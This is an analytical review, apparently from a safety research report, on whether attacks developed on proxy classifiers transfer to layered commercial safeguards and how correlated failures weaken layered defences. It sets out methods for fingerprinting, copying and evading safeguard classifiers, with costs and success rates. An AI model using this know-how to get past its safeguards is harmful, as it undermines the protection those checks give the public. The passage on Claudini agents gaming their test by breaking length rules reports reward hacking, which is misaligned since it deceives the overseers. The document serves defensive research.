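For jailbreaks, the open classifier added little, on average about one more jailbreak out of 78. The largest relative improvement that Hackett and colleagues report, 33%, is a rise from 9 to 12, which could easily be chance. For one method, using the open classifier's ranking made the attack less effective.

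The gain for prompt injections was larger, about six percentage points, and seven of the eight methods improved. One possible reason is that Protect AI v2 was trained to detect prompt injections but not jailbreaks, so it was a suitable proxy for only one of Azure's two tasks. The difference could also come from the texts themselves, since Hackett and colleagues note that jailbreaks tend to be longer and more complex, which makes changing single words less effective.

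Hackett and colleagues assumed unlimited queries to Azure, so their experiment does not show that a proxy can replace access to the target. They also tested only the input classifier. They acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure whether the changed texts still worked on a language model, where heavily disguised jailbreaks often fail.

Cruder attacks that alter characters instead of words and need no proxy got 60% of the jailbreaks past Azure on average. An attacker gains little from a proxy against a classifier with such basic weaknesses.

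### Later tests

No later study appears to have repeated the STACK transfer experiment. McKenzie and colleagues reported the same 71% and 33% in the version published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. Several newer studies tested parts of the question and got very different results.

Some studies found that attacks carried over well. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), attack prompts written with the help of Llama 3.1 8B got past four safeguard models from Meta and OpenAI about 82% of the time on average. This figure covers only whether the prompts got past the safeguard models, not whether they led to harmful answers. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) reports that texts rewritten to evade one content-moderation model kept some of their effect on models not used in the rewriting.

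*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (2026) covers language models that look for security flaws in software. Strings optimised on open models hid flaws from GPT-5-mini 44% of the time and from the other commercial models 87% to 99% of the time. These detectors do a different job from jailbreak filters, and the attacker only has to keep the program working rather than get a useful answer from a second model.

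*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) found much weaker transfer. It had large commercial models rate the risk of 49 harmful prompts with GCG suffixes that had fooled a small classifier. Nineteen of these models flagged between 49% and 96% of the prompts. The better ones detected the harmful request despite the suffix. A developer who can afford to use a large model as a classifier may therefore be much less exposed to attacks built on small ones, at least if the attacks are this simple.

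In FAR.AI's own follow-up, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems but not staged attacks. They excluded every method that searches iteratively against a target, naming Confirm as an example, and instead combined known jailbreak techniques into fixed attacks not optimised for any particular model. They adapted most of these techniques because developers tend to patch exact prompts that circulate publicly.

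Experts put together 500 combinations, of which 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, meaning they succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area of misuse. There were 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks did not come from a proxy pipeline, but they show how much the success of a fixed attack can depend on the target. The 33% success rate in the STACK experiment could have been much higher or lower against a second target.

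## How closely can an outsider's proxy match a hidden pipeline?

McKenzie and colleagues built their proxy from an ordinary chat model, as an attacker who knew nothing about the target's classifiers might. An attacker who learns more about the target can build a closer copy, but some ways of learning about it leave traces the developer can see.

| Source of the proxy | What it reveals about the target | Reported cost | What the target's developer can see |
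|---|---|---|---|
| Generic open model, prompted as a classifier | Only what language models have in common | About $30 of computing for the search | Nothing until the final attack |
| Published safeguard model | Almost everything if the target uses it, otherwise little | Free download, plus 50 test questions per candidate | The test questions |
| Open sibling of the deployed safeguard | The approach behind it, but not its policy or thresholds | Free download | Nothing until the final attack |
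| Public moderation service | Real scores from a commercial classifier, perhaps not the one in the pipeline | The price of the queries, if any | Every text, if the same company runs both |
| Substitute trained on the target's decisions | An approximation of those decisions | 1,100 to 1,600 queries in one study, under $85 in another | Every query |

### Generic models and published safeguards

A generic model is the easiest proxy to obtain but the least informative. Wu and colleagues' attacks generally transferred worst to systems from Anthropic and OpenAI, so a generic model may also be least useful against the systems for which an attacker most needs a proxy.

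A published safeguard is a much better proxy if the target uses the same one. Many companies that build chatbots use published safeguards. Llama Guard 3 alone had 335,571 downloads in March 2025, according to *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test to find out which safeguard a system contains.

The test relies on each safeguard's own mistakes. For each candidate, the researchers took 50 simple, harmless questions and searched for added text that would make this candidate wrongly flag them, while other classifiers still accepted them. They then sent the altered questions to the system and counted the refusals:

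```
match score = (min(r, c) / c)²

r = share of the questions that the system refuses
c = share that the candidate flags when run alone
```

A score above 0.5 counts as a match, so the system must refuse at least 71 questions for every 100 the candidate flags. To test for an output classifier, the attacker asks the main model to repeat the altered question, so that the classifier reads it as part of the answer.

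Yang and colleagues tried this with four candidates on 22 systems, built from two main models with ten different safeguards or none. Every verdict was correct, as were those on 36 more systems with various combinations of input and output safeguards. The test also detected two Aegis models, which Nvidia fine-tuned from the original Llama Guard. They scored 1.00 and 0.81 on the test for that model, so fine-tuning on new data had not removed all of its quirks. The margins were narrower for output classifiers. A system with Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 on the test for Llama Guard 2, just under the threshold.

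A high score for one candidate is not conclusive, because a system that refuses any strange text would match every candidate equally well. More importantly, all the candidates were open models. Yang and colleagues call identifying a proprietary safeguard a harder problem and did not attempt it. The test contains no harmful requests, but it still leaves some traces, because the safeguard flags most of the 50 questions if the attacker guesses right.

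A published safeguard may still be a useful proxy when the target uses a different one. Huang, Xiu and colleagues (*DualBreach*, 2025) optimised attacks against Llama Guard 3 and tried them on four other safeguards, including OpenAI's and Google's moderation services. In their method, a language model first rewords each harmful request to look harmless, and the wording is then adjusted using gradients from Llama Guard 3 and a small open chat model. The table gives averages over three sets of 100 requests.

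| Share of requests accepted (%) | Plain | Reworded | Reworded and optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 95 | 95 |
| Nvidia NeMo | 46 | 99 | 99 |
| Guardrails AI | 34 | 91 | 92 |
| OpenAI's service | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Google's service | 41 | 35 | 43 |

The optimised attacks got past three of the four other safeguards almost every time, but rewording alone did nearly as well, so little of this success came from the proxy. Optimisation made a clear difference only on Google's service, where it mostly offset the drop in success that rewording had caused.

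Huang and colleagues' best-known result is a 93.67% success rate against GPT-4 guarded by Llama Guard 3, with an average of 1.77 queries per success. It is weak evidence about how well a proxy can match a hidden pipeline, because the attacker had the weights of the same safeguard the target used. PAP, which uses no gradients, reached 88.33% in the same test.

### Open siblings

Some developers publish a model closely related to a safeguard they use internally. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes that model as an open-weight implementation of an approach the company developed for Safety Reasoner, an internal tool. Anyone can download and study gpt-oss-safeguard without contacting OpenAI.

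The gpt-oss-safeguard download leaves out much of what an attacker would want to know. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model judges text against a written policy, which each user supplies with their own categories, definitions and thresholds. The weights don't include OpenAI's policies for Safety Reasoner, and the company can change those policies while the system is running.

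According to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, smaller and faster classifiers decide which content the deployed tool, Safety Reasoner, assesses. It sometimes runs asynchronously so that users don't have to wait. An attacker could evade Safety Reasoner by fooling either it or the classifiers that select its content, but the published model is a guide only to Safety Reasoner itself.

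The same approach can work for the main model. *NeuroStrike* (2025) trains a jailbreak generator on an open counterpart of a closed model, on the assumption that both received similar safety training. Most of this work happens offline, so the closed model's developer is unlikely to notice it.

It is hard to say in general how far models from the same family share weaknesses. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) attacked two sizes of the vision-language model LLaVA-1.6 with separately optimised images. The attacks succeeded on 16.7% of requests to the larger model and 34.3% to the smaller one, and at least one model failed on 38.9%. Both therefore failed on 12.1%, about twice the 5.7% expected if their failures were unrelated. Some requests are easier on any model, which could account for part of the overlap. The larger model also resisted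 most of the requests on which the smaller one failed.

### Learning from the target's decisions

An attacker can also train a substitute to imitate a classifier's decisions. This is easiest with a public moderation service, because the attacker can query the classifier directly instead of through a main model.

Huang and colleagues trained substitutes for OpenAI's service on 1,100 scored texts and for Google's on 1,600. They argue that this adds few queries to an attack, since the training comes to 1.1 or 1.6 queries per jailbreak when spread over 1,000 jailbreaks. They drew the texts from varied collections, including business reviews and trivia questions, so the queries do not centre on one harmful request as they would in a direct search.

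Huang and colleagues judged the substitutes partly by whether they accepted about as many harmful requests as the original. The substitutes for OpenAI's service came within ten percentage points of its acceptance rate in every comparison. Those for Google's service usually accepted far too many plain requests, 55% to 73% in eight of nine comparisons, while the service itself accepted 30% to 47%. The researchers suggest this may be because Google's service sets no definite threshold.

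The close match with OpenAI's service is limited evidence of similarity, because the service accepted 86% to 99% of plain harmful requests at the threshold the researchers used. A substitute that accepted everything would have come within 14 percentage points. Matching acceptance rates also don't show that two classifiers make the same decisions, since each could accept 45 of the same 100 requests without accepting any in common. A service this lenient is unlikely to be the classifier that guards OpenAI's strongest models against biological misuse, so even a perfect copy of it might be a poor proxy for that pipeline.

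Copying a deployed chatbot's safeguards is harder, because the attacker sees only the whole system's replies. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3 in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*. They trained a small Llama model to respond as each system would, had that system score the responses, and generated new training texts where the copy and the original differed most. They report a match of over 0.92 for less than $85 in query fees.

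The 0.92 comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about values, which covers nine ethical and philosophical dimensions. The copies did much worse at resisting jailbreaks. Llama Guard rated the toxicity of responses to a set of jailbreaks on a scale from 0 to 1. ChatGPT's responses averaged 0.025 and its copy's averaged 0.201. The averages were 0.114 and 0.277 for DeepSeek and its copy, and 0.054 and 0.294 for Qwen3 and its copy. The gaps were smaller on a set of prompt injections.

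Yao and colleagues did not test whether jailbreaks developed on the copies work on the originals, so their study does not show whether the copies would be useful proxies. It is also unclear what they copied. If the main model wrote the scores, the copy may have learned the main model's values rather than a separate classifier's decisions.

Yao and colleagues' method is also much easier to notice than a download, because it draws on thousands of jailbreaks and repeatedly asks the target to judge the results. They list monitoring for such patterns as one countermeasure, along with withholding or obscuring replies to suspicious queries.

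An outsider who asks only harmless questions to avoid suspicion might not get a useful copy. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) studied a copy of a medical model trained only on safe answers, and reports that the copying broke the safety alignment. Such a copy would be a poor guide to what the original refuses.

### Agreement on ordinary and on disguised requests

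A proxy can match the target's decisions on nearly everything ordinary users write and still be useless for developing attacks. Suppose an attacker compares two classifiers on 1,000 normal requests and 200 harmful requests disguised in various ways.

| | Both accept | Only the proxy accepts | Only the target accepts | Both block | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 normal requests | 940 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 95% |
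| 200 disguised requests | 4 | 36 | 16 | 144 | 74% |

The 95% figure is high mostly because normal requests are harmless. A classifier that accepted everything would agree with this target on 97% of normal requests.

Even the 74% is misleading, because almost all of it comes from disguises that fool neither classifier. The attacker cares about the 40 that fool the proxy, and four of these (10%) also fool the target. But the target accepts 20 of all 200 disguises, also 10%, so the attacker would have done just as well by picking at random. If 16 of the 40 had fooled the target, with each classifier's total unchanged, testing on the proxy would have raised the attacker's chances from 10% to 40%, while agreement on the disguised requests would have risen only from 74% to 86%.

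Real safeguards easily agree on ordinary text because they flag so little of it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) ran Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge on 257,210 sentences that had passed several filters for training data. Each model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences, or at most 4.2%, so any two must agree on more than 91% even if they never flag the same sentence. But the kinds of content they flagged were quite different, partly because the models use different lists of categories. About 69% of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 75% of MD-Judge's concerned representation and toxicity.

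The way an attacker searches for a weakness in one classifier can also affect whether other classifiers share it. Yang and colleagues searched for text that Llama Guard 3 would wrongly flag. When they required the text to look safe to other classifiers, other safeguards rarely flagged it. Without that requirement, WildGuard flagged 86% of the results too. The classifiers therefore had both shared and separate weaknesses. However, these were false alarms, and a jailbreak needs a classifier to miss harmful text.

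An attacker who wants a faithful proxy should therefore compare it with the target on disguised harmful requests, which are the requests a developer's monitoring is most likely to catch. Ordinary requests are the safest to send but the least useful for this comparison.

### AI agents that design the attacks

An attacker with a proxy still needs a good search method, and AI agents can now develop these. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms, their past results and a script for testing new ones. The agents wrote an algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, usually about 100 times.

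In one experiment, the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, developed algorithms against the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard using a single harmful request. The researchers then tested them on 40 other requests from ClearHarm about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best existing algorithm made the safeguard accept 48% of these, while the best algorithms from two runs reached 75% and 80%. The existing algorithm had come closer to its objective on the original request than either new one, so performance on that request poorly predicted performance on the others.

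The attacks only had to fool the safeguard. Nobody tested whether the altered requests would also have fooled Safety Reasoner or gotten a useful answer from a main model.

In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms to make three small open models produce random text. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model that Meta had trained to resist it. The best one succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best existing algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. The target was from a different model family than the three small models, and the agents had never worked on it.

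In *Claudini*, the method transferred between models, but the algorithm searched for a new attack on each one, using that model's gradients. The paper therefore does not show that text optimised on a proxy works better on a hidden target, and it notes that its methods require white-box access.

The agents probably make the proxy stage cheaper, mainly by saving labour. The computing for McKenzie and colleagues' proxy search cost little, but finding a working configuration took considerable effort, and these agents automate that kind of tuning. However, *Claudini* compares algorithms at a fixed computing budget, so it shows stronger attacks with the same amount of computing, not equally strong attacks with less. Running the agents is an additional cost.

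The agents also needed some supervision. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent began to game the test, for instance by making its added text longer than the rules allowed. The measured result improved, but the attacks did not work better on new requests. Most of the useful progress came from combining and tuning published methods, and the agents did much worse without the library of earlier work.

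A more efficient search on the proxy may not help much against a strong commercial pipeline. The harder problems are making the proxy resemble the target and testing the results before the developer closes the attacker's account. A more powerful search could even make transfer worse by overfitting to the proxy.

### What a proxy cannot copy

An outsider cannot download a developer's private training data or the private models it builds its classifiers from. For some of their experiments, Cunningham and colleagues trained classifiers on scores from another classifier they had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. An attacker can imitate the resulting classifiers' decisions, but cannot start from the same weights or train on the same examples. McKenzie and colleagues expect both private data and a private base model to make transfer harder.

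Probes are even harder for an outsider to match, because they depend closely on the internal states of one model (*COGNIT-Guard*, 2026). An outsider also can't easily train a substitute on the decisions of Anthropic's probe, since users never see the flags that the second stage clears. Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers. A proxy built entirely from external classifiers may therefore lack the probe's weaknesses and have others instead.

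Thresholds and policies are easier to estimate, since the attacker can compare requests that pass with similar ones that don't. But the estimate may soon be out of date. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier for Fable 5 two months after release, which would have immediately made any earlier copy less accurate.

A proxy keeps no record of an attacker's earlier attempts, so it treats the fortieth like the first. By then, a deployed system may have sent a warning, restricted the account or passed the conversations to a human reviewer. The attacker can add a copy of the published rules to the proxy, but cannot test how a reviewer will decide or know how much suspicion the account has already attracted.

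## How much protection do several layers give when their failures are linked?

A second layer helps only with attacks that the first one misses. If both layers tend to miss the same attacks, the second adds little, however well it does when tested alone.

### Two layers that each miss one attack in ten

Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of a set of attacks. If their failures are independent, the second misses 10% of whatever gets past the first, so 1% of the attacks get past both.

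To allow for linked failures, let A be 1 when the first layer misses an attack and 0 when it catches it, and let B be the same for the second layer. Both layers miss only when A × B is 1, so the chance of a joint miss is the average of A × B. That average equals the product of the two separate averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation r times the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), which gives:

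```
P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))
             = p² + r × p(1 − p)        if each layer misses a share p
```

With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the weaker layers both miss an attack 5.5 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, and the stronger layers about 50 times as often. A developer with good classifiers who assumes independence will therefore underestimate joint misses by a larger factor. The second layer still catches about half of the attacks that get past the first.

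Linked errors weaken protection against attacks, but they also reduce wrongful refusals of harmless requests. If two layers each wrongly refuse 10% of harmless requests, the pipeline refuses 19% of them when the errors are independent, but only 14.5% when their correlation is 0.5.

### What links the failures

Two layers can fail together without sharing a flaw, because some attacks are harder to catch. Suppose half the attacks are crude and half are subtle. Both layers catch all the crude ones, and each independently misses 20% of the subtle ones. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks overall, but 2% get past both, twice the 1% we would expect if their failures were independent across all attacks.

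In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tried to separate this effect from shared flaws. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna, including an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes and a filter for improbable text. They searched for jailbreaks against each safeguard separately and checked whether the searches succeeded on the same harmful requests. The correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 when they excluded the guard model, which blocked nearly everything.

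Shared weaknesses may not explain all of the correlation between the safeguards' failures, because some requests were easier to get answered even without safeguards. Two runs of the same search against Vicuna with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62. Controlling for this difference in difficulty removed 71% of the average correlation on Vicuna and 34% on Llama 2, which refuses more. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not show that their designs were the reason.

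These correlations compare requests, whereas the formula requires both layers to receive the same text. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 texts through every safeguard on Vicuna, two safeguards that blocked nothing had a correlation of exactly 1. Two layers can therefore be highly correlated simply because their thresholds are too lenient to stop the attack.

Layers can also be linked more directly, by sharing a base model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same base architecture gave the same wrong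 answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Classifiers from two leading developers may therefore differ less than they seem to.

A pipeline's protection, though, depends on how often its classifiers miss the same harmful texts, and agreement on wrong answers to multiple-choice questions is only weak evidence of that. A classifier judging a harmful text has only one possible wrong answer, "safe", so two classifiers that both err always agree.

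Training two classifiers on the same data can leave them with the same gaps. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested three open detectors, each made by fine-tuning BERT, an older language model, on a mix of harmless prompts and known attacks. Automated search succeeded more than 90% of the time against two of them and 71% of the time against the third. The search developed new attacks for each detector, so these results don't show whether the same texts would fool all three.

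Layers can also fail together because they read the same text. McKenzie and colleagues hid the request from the output classifier, but this did not fully separate the layers, because their attack had the main model repeat text written by the attacker. They expect real pipelines to include some classifiers that read both the request and the answer, since ambiguous cases require it.

### Combined defences against known attacks

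Luo and Han's study comparing jailbreaks with plain requests mainly tested combined defences. It covered 19 attacks and 15 defences, applied at three stages. Input guards block requests, input modifications add text such as a reminder to behave safely, and output guards block answers.

Luo and Han first chose five attacks that worked well on undefended models. They ranked the defences at each stage by how well each one preserved the quality of ordinary answers, as judged by another model. They tested the best defences against the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then combined the most promising ones across stages and recommended three configurations.

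| Priority | Configuration | Average cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Usefulness | Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Low memory use | Two small input guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

The third configuration has the fewest layers but reduces quality the most, so the loss depends on which guards a developer picks as well as how many.

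The configurations also worked on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where they cut attack success by 85% to 100% on a mostly new set of harmful requests. The two larger configurations refused 7% to 8% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and the smallest refused 1.2%. Without the defences, neither model refused any of these harmless prompts.

Success rates vary widely between attacks, which these averages don't show. The full results include success rates for the input guards alone, the output guards alone, and both together in the second configuration. If the two sets of guards failed independently, the combined rate would be roughly the product of the separate rates, divided by the rate with no guards.

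| Attack success rate (%) | Input guards alone | Output guards alone | Both, if independent | Both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqBreak on Vicuna | 19 | 56 | 11 | 20 |
| SeqBreak on GPT-3.5 | 21 | 55 | 12 | 16 |
| ReNeLLM on Vicuna | 48 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| ReNeLLM on GPT-3.5 | 50 | 9 | 5 | 4 |

SeqBreak hides a harmful request among a series of other tasks. On Vicuna, the output guards alone stopped 44% of the SeqBreak attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but they apparently stopped none of those that got past the input guards. Against ReNeLLM, another attack, the same guards complemented each other well. The correlation between two layers' failures therefore changes with the attack.

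This is only a rough check. Each rate counts a request as a success if any of several tries worked, but a single try must get past both sets of guards. If failures were independent, the combined success rate would therefore be even lower than the product of the rates, which makes the SeqBreak result more striking. But differences of a few percentage points are unreliable here. For another attack, success rose from 0% to 3% when Luo and Han added output guards, even though these can only block answers.

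The main limitation is that nobody adapted the attacks to the defences. One small input guard cut the Adaptive attack's success rate from 100% to 0% on both models. But Adaptive was a single published template in this test, so a classifier that recognises it can block it every time. An attacker who noticed this would rewrite the template. Luo and Han acknowledge that their selection may miss attacks aimed at specific defences. They argue that choosing attacks to suit the defences would have introduced a different bias, and that testing every attack against every defence would have taken too many resources.

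### When the attacker adapts

A miss rate is an average over a set of test attacks that the attacker didn't choose. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of 1,000 test attacks, and their failures on this set are independent. About ten attacks get past both, so the combined miss rate is 1%. An attacker who picked from the set at random would succeed at that rate, but a real attacker can keep trying until one attack works and then reuse it. If that attack is a universal jailbreak, most of the attacker's later requests could succeed, even though neither layer has changed.

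The attacker can also search for inputs outside the test set, or combine text that gets past the first layer with text that gets past the second. Even if the layers failed independently on the original 1,000 attacks, that doesn't limit how well these methods can work. Engineers use similar formulas to predict when backup components will fail together, but Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that those models assume a fixed pattern of demands. An attacker chooses the demands and can look for weaknesses the layers share.

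*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested an image classifier protected by three detectors of altered images, where an image had to get past all three. With full knowledge of the system, the researchers could still fool it with changes too small for people to notice. The average size of the change rose from 0.11 without detectors to 0.18 with all three.

They also built attacks on one detector at a time and tried them on the others. Attacks built on two of the detectors fooled the third more than 90% of the time, while attacks built on that third detector fooled the other two only about 20% of the time. The third detector therefore added little protection against anyone who had already beaten one of the others. Defenders may be slightly better off against jailbreaks than against image attacks, because a heavier disguise can spoil the model's answer, whereas having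 to change an image slightly more barely hinders the attacker.

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences for language models, most with reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their search to each defence and used a great deal of computing power, and their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The success rate against one model trained to resist prompt injection rose from 2% on a fixed test to 96%, and a method for training models against jailbreaks failed every time.

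On a subset of the tests, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while more than 500 people in a red-teaming competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues write that stacking more detectors "does not resolve the underlying robustness problem", and that their attacks also got past combined guardrails. But their main results are for single defences, and many concern prompt injection. When attacking filters, their search also received each detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking a commercial pipeline would not normally see. They wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take, so a 90% success rate is weak evidence of how often attackers with small budgets would succeed. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

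Even an adaptive test covers only the kind of attack it uses. Alotaibi and Ahmed's filter for improbable text blocked every prompt with a GCG-style suffix, but none of 100 prompts made of fluent sentences. A search that recombined stock sentences succeeded 3% of the time against their guard model, compared with 74% against the unprotected model. When a language model rewrote the requests, success against the guard rose to 19%, with about a thirtieth as many attempts.

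Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of these attempts still failed. But 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard apparently stopped very little of this attack. The comparison may somewhat understate the guard's effect, because their searches against safeguards generally started from prompts that had already worked on the model without safeguards.

Combining the results of separate adaptive tests can also mislead. In a test of six safeguards without the guard model, separate searches got past all six on 47% of requests, but an attack on the assembled stack succeeded on 57%. The gap was in the same direction for all four pairs tested.

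Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the layers, but luck could explain much of it. A search sometimes fails on a request where another run would have succeeded, and requiring several separate searches to succeed adds more chances for this to happen. By the formula above, two searches that each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, both succeed on about 67%. Two layers that did nothing would therefore seem to stop about a tenth of the successful attacks.

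Interactions between safeguards clearly affect harmless requests, where the results don't depend on luck in a search. When the seven safeguards each ran alone, at least one led to a refusal on 60% of these requests, but the full stack refused 83%. Two of the safeguards change what the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

Together, the six weaker layers reduced the adaptive search's success rate from 74% to 57%, while the best of them alone reduced it to 65%. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone.

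### Two readings of the transfer results

On a pessimistic reading, the STACK results show that layers fail against a planned attack. On the same pipeline and questions, PAP never succeeded, while the staged attack succeeded 71% of the time when tuned on the target and 33% of the time when built on a proxy. A developer who had tested only with PAP would have concluded that the pipeline was almost perfectly secure. In their plain-language summary, McKenzie and colleagues recommend testing layered systems with attacks designed to get past several layers.

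On an optimistic reading, the layers still removed most of the danger and made attacks harder, even for an attacker who had planned to defeat the pipeline. PAP succeeded on 99% of the questions when Qwen3-14B had no safeguards. The transferred attack had a success rate of 33%, which is two thirds lower.

That two-thirds reduction applies only to the transferred attack. Against the attack tuned on the target, the reduction was 28% (from 99% to 71%). A pipeline's protection against a given attacker depends on the best attack available to that attacker, so the two-thirds figure holds only if attackers get no feedback from the target. The transferred attack's 33% success rate could also be too high an estimate for an attacker with no access to the target's separate classifiers, or too low for one with a better search on the proxy.

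McKenzie and colleagues report that their best tuned attack did nearly as well on the full pipeline as on the main model alone, so the classifiers were stopping little of it. Most of the drop from 99% came from the added text distracting the model from the question. This distraction still protects the public, because the attacker has to add that text to get past the classifiers. But the protection is fragile, since they tuned each part separately and suggest that future attacks could also optimise for keeping the answer useful.

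Attackers do face an extra cost, but neither the $30 of computing for the transferred attack nor the $1,000 for the tuned one would stop a determined group. The risk of losing the account is a larger obstacle, mainly for the tuned attack, because its search has to run on the target. The transferred attack therefore weakens the part of the optimistic reading that relies on cost.

How much the transferred attack's 33% success rate matters depends on what the attacker needs. Suppose a project requires correct answers to five questions, and success on each is independent of the others. The attacker gets all five 95% of the time from the bare model, 18% of the time with the tuned attack, and 0.4% of the time with the transferred one. If any one answer would be enough, the transferred attack succeeds 87% of the time. In practice, attempts at questions on the same subject probably succeed or fail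 together, which would raise the 0.4% and lower the 87%.

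## What makes transfer harder, and what does it cost the defender?

An attacker with a proxy does most of the trial and error on it, so limiting what the target reveals gives the developer only modest protection. Making the target unlike any model the attacker can download should help more. The table compares six measures on this basis.

| Measure | What the attacker relies on | Effect on a transferred attack | Effect on tuning on the target | Main cost |
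|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that look alike and take equal time | Knowing which component blocked a request | Small | Large | Slower service, less helpful error messages |
| Private training data or base model | A proxy with the target's weaknesses | Probably large, but unmeasured | None directly | Training a safeguard, fewer outside tests |
| No release of close siblings | A near-copy to download | Large if the sibling is close | Small | Other developers lose a safeguard |
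| Checks during generation | A classifier that reads only finished answers | Probably stops the STACK version | Moderate | More computing and false alarms |
| Monitoring of whole accounts | Enough tries before a ban | Small to moderate | Large | Human review, wrongly suspended users |
| Quick retraining | A jailbreak that keeps working | Large, once the developer knows of it | Forces a new search | Staff time, often more refused harmless requests |

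Most of these entries rest on reasoning or indirect evidence. The STACK transfer experiment used only one proxy and one target, so it can't show how much any single measure would have lowered the 33% success rate.

### Refusals that look alike

If all refusals look the same, an attacker who tunes an attack on the target can no longer work through its components one at a time. The developer can easily give every refusal the same wording, but making the timing identical means slowing the fastest refusals down to match the slowest. For example, if an input classifier blocked requests in a tenth of a second and an output classifier stopped answers after ten seconds, a user whose harmless question the input classifier wrongly blocked would have to wait ten seconds to find out. Random delays would make users wait less, but an attacker can average them out over many requests.

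Equal timing also conflicts with showing an answer as the model writes it, because users can tell that a request has passed the input classifier once an answer begins to appear. To hide this, the developer would have to hold back every answer until it was complete.

Developers would also have to drop the labels that let their business customers' software send a blocked request to another model.

None of this helps much against a transferred attack. The attacker has already developed the text against each classifier on the proxy and queries the target only to choose between finished candidates. Uniform refusals slow that choice, but they have no effect if the first candidate works.

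### Distance from public models

The best evidence that private safeguards are harder to attack from a proxy comes from Angell and colleagues' distillation experiment, in which jailbreaks transferred better after one model had learned to imitate another. Training a safeguard on private data, or building it from a private base model, should make transfer harder, and McKenzie and colleagues also expect this.

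Private training data alone may reduce transfer less than a developer hopes, though the size of the effect is unclear. In Angell and colleagues' study, some pairs of dissimilar models were still vulnerable to much the same jailbreaks. Demontis and colleagues' attacks on small classifiers transferred even though the proxies were trained on different data from the targets.

A strong private safeguard is also expensive. Anthropic's first generation of classifiers needed 23% more computing, and this, along with their refusal rate, made them less practical to deploy, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Their later design needs far less computing. A public classifier of the same size would cost the same to run, but a private one also requires its own data and training. Companies that cannot afford this often use a published safeguard, and an attacker can then download the same classifier that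 protects the target.

Developers can make transfer harder by withholding near-copies of a deployed safeguard, which share weaknesses with it that unrelated models often don't. Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern with jailbreak images. An attacker without a near-copy can still query the safeguard and train a substitute on its decisions, but the developer can see those queries.

A developer can also lower the classifier's threshold, so that attackers have to disguise their requests more heavily. This should especially hurt transferred attacks, because the attacker can't see how much further the target's score has to fall. But a lower threshold also blocks more requests from legitimate users. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block a large fraction of requests the company considers low-risk, such as requests to identify vulnerabilities that other tools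 can already find.

Heavier disguises have also tended to make the model's answers worse, which gives the developer some protection. That protection may not last. Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research that found this loss of quality disappears as models become more capable.

### Checks during generation

Checking the answer as the model writes it should stop McKenzie and colleagues' transferred attack, but may not stop the one they tuned. Such checks therefore look more useful against transfer than against tuning, although the evidence for this is a single failed attempt to transfer text that works from the beginning of an answer.

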